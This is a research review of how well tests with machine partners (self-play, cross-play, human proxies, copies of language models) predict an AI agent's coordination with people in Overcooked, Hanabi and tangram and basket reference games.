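Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, compared rankings of five methods for training Overcooked agents. One was ordinary self-play. The others all train an agent with a varied population of partners:

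- Fictitious Co-Play uses self-play agents saved at different stages of training.
- MEP rewards the population for acting in varied ways.
- HSP rewards some partners for particular actions, such as fetching onions, as well as for serving soup.
- COLE keeps extending the population to deal with partners its agents work badly with.

The human ranking came from 145 people, who played one-minute rounds with each agent in two ring-shaped kitchens. Coordination Ring is cramped, while Counter Circuit is larger and lets the cooks pass onions across a long central counter. Wang and colleagues also ranked the methods with self-play agents, with human proxies, and with "diversified" partners they built to demand a wide range of skills. In the table, 1 is the best rank.

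| Kitchen | Partners | HSP | MEP | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| | Human proxies | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | Diversified | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |
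| | Human proxies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| | Diversified | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |

In Counter Circuit, COLE ranked first and HSP fourth with the self-play partners, but HSP ranked first and COLE fourth with people. All eight rankings put the self-play method last, which raises every correlation. When only the other four methods are compared, the correlations between rankings with self-play partners and rankings with people fall to 0.40 and −0.80. Testing with self-play partners could therefore rule out the worst method, but in Counter Circuit it would have misled anyone choosing among the other four.

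Five methods can be ranked in 120 orders. A random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.90 or more about 4% of the time, 0.70 or more about 12% of the time, and 0.10 or more almost half the time. The diversified partners' results are therefore unlikely to be luck. But their advantage over the human proxies comes only from one kitchen, Counter Circuit, where the proxies put two methods, HSP and MEP, in the wrong order. The correlations also treat the human ranking as exact, although methods with similar scores could easily swap places with a new group of players.

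### How the diversified partners work

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-play agents make poor test partners because they resemble the partners that many methods use in training. An agent may do well with them because they are familiar, so its success is weak evidence of how well it would work with an unfamiliar partner.

To build more varied partners, the researchers gave each one its own reward function, made up of the ordinary score plus rewards or penalties for up to three kinds of event. For example, a partner might lose 20 points whenever it took a dish from the dispenser and gain 3 points for each ingredient it put in a pot. A second agent trained alongside each partner for the ordinary score alone, and so learned roughly the best way to play with that partner. The researchers discarded any partner that could not deliver a single soup even with this teammate, and generated up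 to 194 candidates.

Many candidate partners require the same behaviour from a teammate. For example, a partner that avoids fetching dishes and one that avoids serving soup might both need a teammate who serves. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the teammates' behaviour instead of the partners'. They counted how often each teammate took actions such as picking up an onion, then looked for a set of partners whose teammates behaved as differently as possible.

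The researchers measured variety as the determinant of a table showing how similar each pair of teammates is. For two teammates with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*², which is 0 if they behave identically (*s* = 1) and 1 if they have nothing in common (*s* = 0). The researchers selected up to 30 partners for each kitchen, including less-trained versions that scored about half as much.

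They also adjusted each score for how well a teammate can do with that partner. If the specially trained teammate scores 80 with an awkward partner and the agent under test scores 60, the agent gets 60/80, or 0.75. This stops a few very capable partners from dominating the average.

The procedure needs no records of human play, but researchers must be able to list the events that matter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a thorough understanding of the task and that the list may leave out things real partners do. The test may also favour HSP, because HSP builds its training partners in much the same way. In Coordination Ring, the test ranked HSP one place higher than people did, but so did the human proxies.

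### A second group of people

The human ranking may not be stable. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) tested four of the same methods with 31 people in *Who is Helping Whom*, using the Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination kitchens. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. The table shows the average scores.

| Method | Counter Circuit: copy of itself | Human proxy | People | Forced Coordination: copy of itself | Human proxy | People |
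|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 100 | 76 | 200 | 200 | 57 |
| MEP | 100 | 140 | 50 | 140 | 180 | 44 |
| HSP | 120 | 160 | 41 | 100 | 180 | 61 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 60 | 100 | 23 | 80 | 120 | 35 |

In Counter Circuit, people did best with COLE, then MEP, HSP and Fictitious Co-Play. In the earlier study, the order for these four was HSP, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and COLE. The two human rankings have a correlation of −0.80.

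The conclusion about the three sets of machine partners reverses if the newer human ranking is the standard. Across these four methods, the correlation with people becomes 0.40 for the self-play partners, −0.40 for the human proxies and −0.80 for the diversified partners. The earlier study had more than four times as many participants, so its ranking is probably more reliable, and the two studies may have used agents from different training runs. Even so, a perfect correlation with one group of people is weak evidence that a machine test will match the next group's ranking.

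The agents also scored between 1.3 and 4.4 times as much with a human proxy as with people. In Counter Circuit, HSP had the highest proxy score, 160, but averaged 41 with people.

### Human proxies in Hanabi

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge applies human proxies to Hanabi on a much larger scale. Dizdarević and colleagues first trained behavioural clones on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, but the clones played poorly in situations missing from those games. When playing with copies of themselves, the two clones for two-player games lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in 11% and 18% of games. The two clones for three-player games did so in 76% and 66%.

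The researchers then trained the clones further in self-play, with a penalty for departing from the moves the original clone would make. This produced four proxies, two for each version of the game. They scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 when paired with copies of themselves, 3 to 4 points more than the clones.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked in three ways that the extra training had not replaced human habits with private ones:

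- They paired the proxies with the original clones. The pairs tended to coordinate either extremely well or not at all, which suggests that they shared conventions but that the clones were still fragile.
- They tested how well the proxies predicted moves in human games held back from training. The two-player proxies' first choice was right 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points less often than the clones'. The human move was among their top four choices 95% of the time.
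- They compared styles of play. When a hint was available, people in the two-player records gave one on 47% of turns, and the proxies did so on 45% and 48%. People and proxies also knew about equally much about a card when they played it.

These checks show that the proxies play much like the people in the records. An agent's score with a proxy may still differ from its score with a person, because a person may react to a strange partner in ways the records do not contain. The researchers call direct play with people the "ultimate validation" of the proxies, but leave it to future work.

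To stop developers from tailoring agents to the proxies, the researchers keep the proxies on a server and limit each registered entrant to 1,000 games. They also released a small set of human games for training, including 1,858 two-player games. The next table shows the two-player results, with cross-play scores for three of the methods from the earlier studies.

| Method | Human games used in training | Mean with proxies | Median with proxies | Published cross-play score |
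|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 | 23.76 |
| Agent trained to partner a clone | Small set | 19.41 | 20 | |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 | |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 | 15.32 to 22.07 |
| Clone improved by self-play with a penalty | Small set | 12.76 | 15 | |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 | 2.52 |
| Clone | Small set | 2.12 | 0 | |

Off-Belief Learning, Other-Play and self-play rank in the same order in cross-play as they do with the proxies. Other-Play also ranked ahead of self-play in Hu and colleagues' 2020 study with people. But two orderings of three methods would match by chance one time in six, and the scores correspond poorly. Self-play's average score was about four times as high with the proxies as in the published cross-play test, even though the challenge gives zero to teams that lose all their lives and the older test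 did not. The challenge used a different self-play algorithm, so the two tests did not score the same agents. Other-Play's cross-play score also depends on whether its training included the card-prediction task.

Other-Play's median score of 19 is well above its mean of 13.91 because it did fairly well in most games but lost all its points in many others. It ranks above Fictitious Co-Play by median but just below it by mean, so which agent ranks higher depends on how much a team minds those losses.

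The results give mixed support to the view that agents need human data. Off-Belief Learning used no human data and beat every agent trained on the small set of games. However, an agent that learned to partner a clone trained on all 101,096 games averaged 22.59, close to the proxies' own 22.76. That agent had the advantage of learning from the same records as the proxies. Predicting human moves well did not ensure a high score, since the clone trained on the small set predicted them better than any other entrant but scored lowest.

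### Whose conventions the proxies follow

All the games in the records follow the H-group conventions, a collection of techniques that players on hanab.live learn. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players combine these techniques in different ways, so the records contain a variety of styles. But the games all come from one community with a shared body of written advice.

The players in the released games also seem to have been strong. The two-player games average 23.37 points, and none scored below 13, whereas *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs on the same website. Hanabi experts in the 2022 study by Hu and colleagues did far better with one another than with beginners. An agent that does well with the proxies could likewise do much worse with a casual player, and the ranking of methods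 could change too.

The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025, over 100 games without Hanabi-specific training. It averaged 5.43 points with the two-player proxies. Adding a description of the H-group conventions to its instructions raised the average to 9.91, so the challenge partly measures knowledge of this community's rules.

Cross-play has a similar problem, because its rankings depend on which machines are in the pool. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, measured cross-play in two ways for published Hanabi agents. With partners trained by the same method, Off-Belief Learning averaged 23.93 and Other-Play with card prediction averaged 23.00. With a mixed pool of rule-based and trained agents, Other-Play led 16.40 to 13.54. The pool included several close relatives of the Other-Play agent,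 which may explain the reversal. Results with the human proxies strongly favoured Off-Belief Learning, although possibly over a different version of Other-Play.

### Four tests of the same methods

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* tests agents in self-play, in cross-play, with human proxies and with real people in one set of experiments. Its method, State-Blocked Coordination, penalises a training partner for getting close to a chosen game state, such as a cook standing in a particular place, so the partner has to find another way to do the task. The agent learns to work with many such partners without being told which state each one is avoiding.

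The researchers compared State-Blocked Coordination with six other methods in the five original Overcooked kitchens, training each method ten times. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one for every combination of method and kitchen. State-Blocked Coordination scored highest in all five kitchens, with the proxies and with people. It also had the highest cross-play score in four kitchens, so the best method in cross-play was also the best with people there. In the fifth, it averaged 493 in cross-play, against 499 for ordinary self-play.

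The researchers chose two of the method's settings separately for each kitchen, apparently by comparing cross-play scores. This tuning makes the method's lead in cross-play less impressive. It also makes the lead with people more informative, because that lead suggests that settings chosen with machine partners also worked well with people.

The rankings with human and machine partners match for first place but not below it. The paper charts human and proxy scores relative to self-play, but the researchers also counted the soups that six of the methods delivered in games with people. The table lists these counts beside the average self-play and cross-play scores for the five kitchens.

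| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Soups delivered per game with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-Blocked Coordination | 306 | 279 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary self-play | 280 | 154 | 1.2 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 222 | 224 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 188 | 126 | 2.6 |
| GAMMA | 148 | 153 | 1.4 |
| MEP | 102 | 108 | 2.1 |

GAMMA trains agents with partners from a model that generates a range of playing styles, and E3T adds random moves to the partner's play. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between cross-play scores and deliveries is 0.03. Among the five methods other than State-Blocked Coordination, it is −0.72, because E3T and MEP had the lowest cross-play scores but delivered the most soups.

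These figures are rough because the delivery counts may leave out soups that the person served, and because one kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, has a large effect on the averages. Each cook can work alone there, and self-play and Fictitious Co-Play scored about twice as much in cross-play as E3T and GAMMA, and more than seven times as much as MEP. Leaving that kitchen out of the cross-play averages raises the correlation across all six methods to 0.46, although the delivery counts still include it.

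The result for E3T may be more than chance, since Jha and colleagues also found that E3T did better than Cross-Environment Cooperation with people but worse in cross-play. This may be because random moves prepare an agent for people who hesitate or make mistakes, which fully trained machine partners seldom do. Wolski and colleagues explain that researchers use the gap between self-play and cross-play scores to judge whether agents are compatible with strangers. E3T had the second-largest gap of the six methods but delivered the second-most soups with people.

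### What the score leaves out

Even a perfect prediction of the score might not show which agent people would prefer to work with. In 2021, Siu and several of the same co-authors compared a rule-based Hanabi agent with one trained by Other-Play. People preferred the rule-based agent, even though the Other-Play agent had strong results with machine partners.

The 2025 study by Siu and colleagues was much larger, with 241 people and eight agents. The agents included rule-based ones, three levels of Off-Belief Learning and one that moved at random. A person and agent's joint score only weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent. Self-play and cross-play scores were weak to moderate predictors, and an agent's ability to work with other AI agents predicted people's preferences better than their joint score with the agent did. Machine tests may therefore measure something people value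 in a partner besides a high score.

Siu and colleagues also suggest that agents should avoid moves that look irrational to a person. They counted, for example, how often an agent discarded a card it already knew it could play. One such move may have little effect on the final score but still make a partner doubt the agent. In Overcooked, participants in Wang and colleagues' study ranked the agents in roughly the order of their scores, so preference and performance may diverge more in some games than in others.

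A team can also score well with little cooperation, because the person may do most of the work. Biswas and colleagues checked for this by counting how often one player's action made the other's next action possible and helped produce a finished soup. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up and cooks it, that counts as one "constructive interdependence", but handing the onion back and forth does not.

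With human partners in Counter Circuit, COLE scored 76 but averaged only 1.9 of these useful exchanges per game. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to rely on each other, it scored a lower 57 but averaged 11.4. Across the games with human partners, the correlation between score and useful exchanges was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. A high score is therefore reasonable evidence of cooperation when the task requires it, but not when each player can manage alone.

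People in Counter Circuit often did something that could have started an exchange, such as putting an onion within the agent's reach. The agents failed to follow up on 70% to 98% of these actions, compared with 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination. Some of the actions may not have been meant to start an exchange, since a person might put an onion down just to free their hands.

To remove this uncertainty, Biswas and colleagues paired the agents with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter for its partner to use. MEP ignored 76% of these opportunities and COLE ignored 89%. HSP and Fictitious Co-Play ignored all of them and scored zero, although HSP had scored the highest of any agent when paired with the human proxy in the same kitchen.

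## Whether pairs that succeed with their own kind succeed in mixed pairs

If success in machine pairs predicts success in mixed pairs, a language model that does well in a referential game with a copy of itself should also do well with a person. Self-play scores were a poor guide to performance with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, but there is more reason for optimism about language models because they learned from human writing. The copies describe things to each other in ordinary English, which a person should also be able to follow.

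### Captions that worked for a machine but not for people

Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) found in *Communication breakdown* that captions in ordinary English were not enough to pick out one video frame from ten nearly identical frames of the same scene. A program called ClipCap wrote the captions, and a second program, the retriever, chose the frame that best matched each one.

Over 1,872 test items, the retriever was right 27.9% of the time with ClipCap's captions and 17.4% of the time with human-written captions. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The result was surprising because the people had seen all ten frames and described what set the target apart, while ClipCap processed only the target and its captions were often barely related to the picture.

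The researchers then gave 1,044 of the items to 36 people recruited online. The table shows how often people and the retriever chose the right frame.

| Who chose the frame | With captions by people | With captions by ClipCap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| Retriever | 16.3% | 50.0% |

The retriever scored 50% by design, because the researchers took all 522 items it had got right with ClipCap's captions and added 522 it had got wrong. The informative figure is people's 12.8%, which is little better than guessing, even though half of these captions had led the retriever to the right frame.

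Part of the gap may exist because both programs used CLIP, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Small differences in those numbers could have affected ClipCap's wording in ways that helped the retriever but meant nothing to a person. Dessì and colleagues could not explain how the retriever did it, and they tested only this pair of programs. Two copies of a language model share every component, so the same thing could happen between them.

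The partners in this study could not ask questions or learn from mistakes. More recent experiments give partners several rounds to adjust to each other.

### Tangrams with GPT-5

In October 2025, Jones and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in their tangram game. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the human players, plus formatting directions, and ran on a low reasoning setting. The researchers kept data from 109 students. They did not tell the students what kind of partner they had. They made students with an AI partner wait, as if the system were looking for another player.

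The table compares the three kinds of pair over the game's five blocks, each of which covers every figure once.

| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | One person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the start | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy at the end | 93% | 99% | About 70% |
| Words per description at the end | 6 | 56 | About 30 |
| Analogical descriptions | 68% | 5% | 24% |
| Geometric descriptions | 12% | 38% | 23% |
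| Descriptions of both kinds | 13% | 57% | 52% |

An analogical description compares the figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater, while a geometric one lists its triangles and squares. The researchers used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to sort the descriptions.

The AI pairs began far behind the human pairs, reached 86% accuracy in the second block and finished ahead. Mixed pairs began at almost the same level as AI pairs but improved much more slowly. Testing the AI with a copy of itself would therefore have predicted the mixed pairs' accuracy almost exactly in the first block but overestimated it by nearly 30 percentage points in the last. If accuracy depended only on each player's skill at the game, the mixed pairs should have finished between 93% and 99%.

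People cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6, while the AI pairs' descriptions barely shortened, from 58 words to 56. Human and mixed pairs both started with a lexical overlap of about 0.23, which rose to 0.43 in human pairs but only to 0.30 in mixed pairs. By the end, AI pairs had about twice the overlap of human pairs, so the two copies were settling on shared descriptions even though the descriptions stayed very long.

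Jones and colleagues also tested whether directors reused wording that had worked. In most combinations, directors repeated more of their previous wording for a figure if it had led to a correct choice than if it had failed. The exception was GPT-5 describing figures to a person, where success made no significant difference (*p* = 0.307). GPT-5 did show the effect when its matcher was another copy of itself.

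### A prompt refined on machine pairs

The mixed pairs might have failed only because GPT-5 wrote long, geometric descriptions that people found hard to use. Jones and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with a "humanlike" prompt, which told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They refined the prompt by watching two copies of GPT-5 play until the descriptions looked like people's and shortened at a similar rate. In one example, a description began as "leaping dancer" followed by a list of shapes, and ended as "leaping dancer" alone.

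With this prompt, pairs of copies had very high accuracy and overlap, and were as brief as humans. The researchers then recruited people to play with one another (32 pairs), with GPT-5 under the original prompt (39 pairs), or with GPT-5 under the new prompt (39 pairs).

With the new prompt, mixed pairs used far fewer words than with the original and were slightly more accurate (*p* = 0.04), and people rated their partner more highly. About 59% of people thought their partner was human, compared with 12% under the original prompt and 84% of those who had a human partner. The descriptions were now as short as those of human pairs, but mixed pairs were still much less accurate (*p* < 0.001) and had less lexical overlap (*p* = 0.004).

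This directly tests whether machine pairs predict mixed pairs, because the model, prompt and game stay the same while the partner changes. A developer might also work this way, refining an agent with machine partners and then giving it to people. The researchers used the machine games to find a prompt that worked better with people, but they judged how human the descriptions looked as well as the score. They could hardly have relied on the score alone, since two copies were already getting 99% right under the original prompt. The copies' success also didn't show how far mixed pairs would remain behind human pairs.

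### Baskets with GPT-5.2

Zeng and colleagues ran a longer and more conversational game, based on the 1986 tangram study by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs. The director saw 12 pictures of baskets in a set order and described them one at a time. The matcher had to find them among 18 pictures and put them in the same order. The partners could chat freely, saw their results only after each full set of 12, and kept the same roles for all four rounds. Every round used the same baskets in a new order.

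The AI player was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off so that it would reply quickly. The human players were recruited online and knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, but not which. Eighty-nine pairs completed the game. The table shows their accuracy for each combination of roles.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
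| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | The lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |

In round 1, an AI director seemed to do at least as well as a human one, whether its matcher was a copy of itself or a person. By round 4, human pairs were above 90% accuracy, AI pairs had fallen to 77%, and accuracy had collapsed when an AI directed a person. The accuracy of AI pairs therefore predicted how well an AI would direct a person reasonably well in the first round but greatly overestimated it in the last, as in the tangram game.

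Part of the decline came from mistakes by the AI director. After the first round, it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong one. It also added new details to descriptions that had already worked. In one mixed pair, the matcher asked about the band and body of an easily confused basket for two rounds and placed it correctly both times. In rounds 3 and 4, the director described other baskets when it should have described that one. When the matcher replied in round 4 that the basket was already in place, the director said this was correct, and the error went uncorrected.

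These mistakes hurt AI matchers less than human matchers. Zeng and colleagues report that an AI matcher sometimes chose the right basket even though the director had described it wrongly, and they could not explain why. They also noticed that some human matchers asked questions at first, then seemed to decide that their partner could not communicate well, and gave up.

Pairs with a human director and an AI matcher exchanged more words and took more turns than any other combination, largely because the matcher kept asking for confirmation. In one case, the director described a rabbit-shaped basket as having red eyes, and the matcher asked whether it had little feet. The director adopted "feet" and eventually dropped "red eyes", but the matcher mentioned the red eyes again in its reply.

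The AI pairs were also wordy, using about 1,350 words in the first round, roughly three times as many as human pairs, and no fewer in the last round. At least 60% of the content words in their descriptions were repeated from the previous round, compared with more than half for human pairs. Shortening "ice skater with one arm out" to "ice skater" scores 1 on this measure of overlap, because both remaining words are repeats, but only 0.33 on the measure used in the tangram study. A high score on the basket measure can therefore come either from keeping a short label or from repeating a long description almost unchanged.

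People noticed the difference, rating a human partner's capability at about 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 5 and GPT-5.2's at about 2.7. Human matchers gave a score of only 2.1 when asked whether working with an AI director had improved over the rounds.

### Pairs of models from different developers

Two copies of GPT-5.2 share the same training and instructions, so pairing them cannot test how the model works with an unfamiliar AI. Zeng and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, trying each pair in both role assignments. The table gives the percentage of baskets each pair placed correctly.

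| Director and matcher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and its copy | 92 | 90 | 84 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 92 | 71 | 75 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 83 | 83 | 75 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25 | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 33 | 50 | 50 | 63 |

Each row in the table, except for pairs of copies, is based on at most two games. One basket changes a game's score by 8 percentage points, so confusion in a single game could produce a result like the 8%. Still, every pairing of different models scored below the average for two copies. If larger samples confirm this, testing a model with one from another developer would predict problems with unfamiliar partners more realistically than testing it with a copy of itself.

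Coordination between different models might still be weak evidence of coordination with people. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so they could share habits that people lack. The low scores with Claude Opus 4.5 may be due to trouble with the game's format, since the researchers had developed their prompts for GPT models.

### Why the two studies disagree about AI pairs

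The studies agree that mixed pairs do worse than human pairs but disagree about AI pairs, which improved to 99% with tangrams and declined to 77% with baskets. The designs differ in many ways that could matter:

- Tangram players learned the result after every description, while basket players waited until they had placed all 12.
- Tangram players swapped roles, so each both used and interpreted the pair's descriptions.
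- Basket players could hold a conversation, which gave them a chance to fix errors but also more text to keep track of.
- GPT-5 had a low reasoning setting, while GPT-5.2 had none.
- People tend to see tangrams as figures, such as a dancer, and a model may have met descriptions of them in its training data. Baskets are real objects that differ in small details.

Members of both teams then ran a joint experiment to explain the disagreement. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) kept the basket study's baskets, fixed roles and free conversation but extended the game to five rounds. They ran 20 games between copies of GPT-5.2 and 20 between copies of the newer GPT-5.5. In half the games, they prompted the models to be concise but informative. In the other half, they told the director to shorten its descriptions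 as much as possible and to use just one or two words in later rounds.

Accuracy was high with both prompts, but pairs used far more words with the general one. Under the general prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs averaged 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs averaged 710. The direct instruction cut these figures by 63% and 76%, respectively. With that instruction, GPT-5.5 pairs went from about five words per basket in the first round to fewer than three in the last. They repeated their earlier wording completely and still placed 97.5% of the baskets correctly.

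Zeng and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies differed because of the style of their prompts. This explanation is convincing for the length of descriptions but not for accuracy. In the tangram study, AI pairs had reached 99% accuracy without being told to be brief. In the follow-up, GPT-5.2 remained accurate under the general prompt, although its accuracy had declined under a similar prompt in the original basket study.

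That decline more likely came from the information the models were given. The original study kept the text of earlier rounds but did not show the models the earlier pictures again, because people could not see them either. But people could remember the baskets, while a language model has no record of an earlier round beyond what is in its prompt. The original instructions also wrongly described the baskets in feedback from previous rounds as "DIFFERENT baskets", when they were the same ones in another order. The follow-up restored the earlier pictures, marked with the correct and incorrect choices, and instructed the models to carry useful names forward.

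The researchers tested these changes only together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Reasoning may also have helped. In the original study, copies of GPT-5.2 played a few games with some reasoning turned on, and those games ended with 11 or 12 of the 12 baskets in place. But the follow-up kept the baskets, the fixed roles, the conversation and the delayed feedback, so none of those features can be enough to make an AI pair decline.

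GPT-5.2 had the same gaps in its record when it played with people in the original study. Some of its worst errors, such as describing the wrong basket in later rounds, are what one would expect from a director with no pictures of the earlier rounds. The collapse with human matchers might therefore be milder in the corrected version, but the follow-up included no human players. The tangram study is better evidence about mixed pairs, because the model's prompt contained the earlier pictures and those pairs still fell well short.

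### Why mixed pairs do worse

A mismatch in style explains only a small part of the gap. With the humanlike prompt, GPT-5 wrote descriptions of about human length, and 53% of them were analogical, not far below the 68% in human pairs, but accuracy with people rose only slightly.

A related explanation is that people shorten descriptions to save effort, while a language model has no reason to do so unless its training or prompt supplies one. This explains the 56-word descriptions in AI pairs well, but not the low accuracy. Longer descriptions should, if anything, be easier to match, and mixed pairs lagged even after the prompt had removed the difference in length. Effort could still matter if a model learns when a short description will be understood, rather than simply following an instruction to be brief. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2026) reports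 better results with people after training that rewarded both success and short messages.

Jones and colleagues favour a third explanation, that people and models interpret the figures differently. Two copies of GPT-5 have the same training and tend to pick out the same features, so each can build on the other's descriptions. A person who looks for a dancer or a rabbit can build less on a model's descriptions. *SceneGram* (2025) also supports the idea that models interpret tangrams differently. It collected human descriptions of tangrams placed in scenes such as a beach or a bathroom, and found that multimodal models did not reproduce the richness and variety of people's interpretations.

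Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, found a similar difference in larger groups. In each of 40 rounds, the members of a group formed random pairs, described the same tangram independently, and then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Some members were agents based on Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The researchers measured agreement by the average similarity in meaning of the final descriptions:

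| Share of agents in the group | Final agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 0.695 |
| One eighth | 0.75 |
| One third | 0.53 |
| One half | 0.59 |
| Three quarters | 0.725 |

Groups made up mostly of people or mostly of agents agreed well, but more evenly mixed groups did not. Before any interaction, agents' descriptions were much more alike than people's, which is consistent with agents seeing the figure the same way. The groups also settled on different content. Real-world analogies made up about 80% of the expressions in groups with few agents, but 5% in groups with mostly agents.

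These results measure agreement rather than success, because nobody had to identify a figure from the descriptions. They also suggest that a more capable model is not always easier to reach agreement with. In the groups that were one-third agents, agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725 when Chen and colleagues replaced the agents with a smaller, weaker version of Qwen.

Two results do not fit neatly with the idea that people and models see things differently. Copies of GPT-5 were only 56% accurate in the first block of the tangram game, though they should have understood each other from the start if they saw the tangrams alike. In the basket game, people understood an AI director with 85% accuracy in the first round, before coordination got worse, so the two partners began with compatible views, at least for baskets.

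A difference in memory could explain the first of these results. After each round, GPT-5 has an exact record of the description and its figure. If the other copy of GPT-5 later repeats the description almost word for word, GPT-5 can easily match it to the record, however odd or long the wording is. A human matcher cannot remember ten descriptions of 58 words each, and a human director will not repeat one exactly. This difference would let AI pairs improve quickly after a poor start, while mixed pairs could not. Jones and colleagues mention that models may be able to recall earlier descriptions without error, but they did not test whether this caused the AI pairs' success.

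The remaining explanation is that models fail to keep track of what their partner has understood. Two behaviors suggest this. GPT-5 did not respond to its own successes with human matchers, and GPT-5.2 tended to add details to descriptions that had already worked. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, observed the same weakness in an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model worked with 40 people on puzzles in which a helper who could see the target pattern told a worker which four of 24 pieces to place and where.

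The same pieces appeared in each of four puzzles, but the pairs did not become more accurate. In one game, a person asked the AI helper whether a move was right. It replied that it could not see the person's progress and went on to the next piece. In another, a person told the AI worker to rotate a piece after placing it, and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. People did most of the adapting. The AI worker referred to pieces by identification number as well as by description, and people began using the numbers too.

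Poelitz and colleagues also compared games in which the helper could see the worker's board with games in which the helper couldn't. Pairs made more errors without the shared view. People would normally make up for this by asking and correcting more, but these pairs asked and corrected less. A model that accepts unclear instructions gives its partner no sign that anything needs correcting. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that expressing uncertainty helps only if the AI does it reliably and the person can interpret and act on it.

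A lack of tracking would do little harm between two copies that describe things alike, since they have few misunderstandings to repair. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, found that GPT-5 agents' wording overlapped just as much across separate conversations as within one. But a lack of tracking cannot be the whole explanation either, because under the humanlike prompt GPT-5 reused successful wording more than unsuccessful wording, and mixed pairs still lagged. In the group experiment, telling the agents to adopt more of their partners' expressions did not significantly change the level of agreement.

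People's attitudes to machines may add to the problem. In the tangram study, people wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to one another, which would slow the move to short labels. Chen and colleagues found that people were at first reluctant to adopt expressions from partners they took to be AI. But these attitudes probably don't explain most of the gap. More than half of the people who played with the humanlike version of GPT-5 believed it was human, and their pairs still did much worse than human pairs.

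The evidence therefore points to different causes in the two games. With tangrams, the model's way of seeing the figures and its exact memory for earlier text probably helped it more with a copy of itself than with a person. With baskets, the larger problems seem to have been losing track of earlier rounds and repairing misunderstandings poorly. An experiment could help separate these causes by giving people the final descriptions from successful AI pairs. If people understood them well, the trouble would lie mainly in how mixed pairs reach agreement. Otherwise, it would lie in the descriptions themselves.

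All of these results depend on the model. The tangram results come from GPT-5 and the basket results from GPT-5.2, and neither team tested another model with people. The follow-up shows that a newer model, GPT-5.5, can be accurate and much briefer with a copy of itself, but the follow-up did not test mixed pairs. Zeng and colleagues warn that short labels might even hinder a partner who sees the object differently, and call for tests in which partners start with different perspectives.

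## Whether success in these tests depends on conventions at all

Two AI agents can do well at a cooperative task without relying on any convention. For example, they may act only on what is literally certain, or describe things at such length that they don't need to agree on anything. Their score is then poor evidence of whether they could follow a person's conventions or form new ones.

In the pet game from *Off-Belief Learning*, a cautious agent can avoid relying on a convention. Instead of signalling with the light, it can remove the barrier, which loses 5 points but shows its partner the animal. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested language models from several developers in this game. The models often used the light but disagreed about what it meant, so they averaged well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed by removing the barrier. When told to avoid any convention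 that an equivalent one could replace, they consistently removed the barrier and scored 5 with each other.

A person would also do well with such a partner, because seeing a cat requires no interpretation. But in games where the partners had to build a convention as they played, the same instruction made the models keep choosing the safe option, and they never built a convention. The researchers call this under-coordination, but they still prefer it to relying on arbitrary conventions, which can fail completely.

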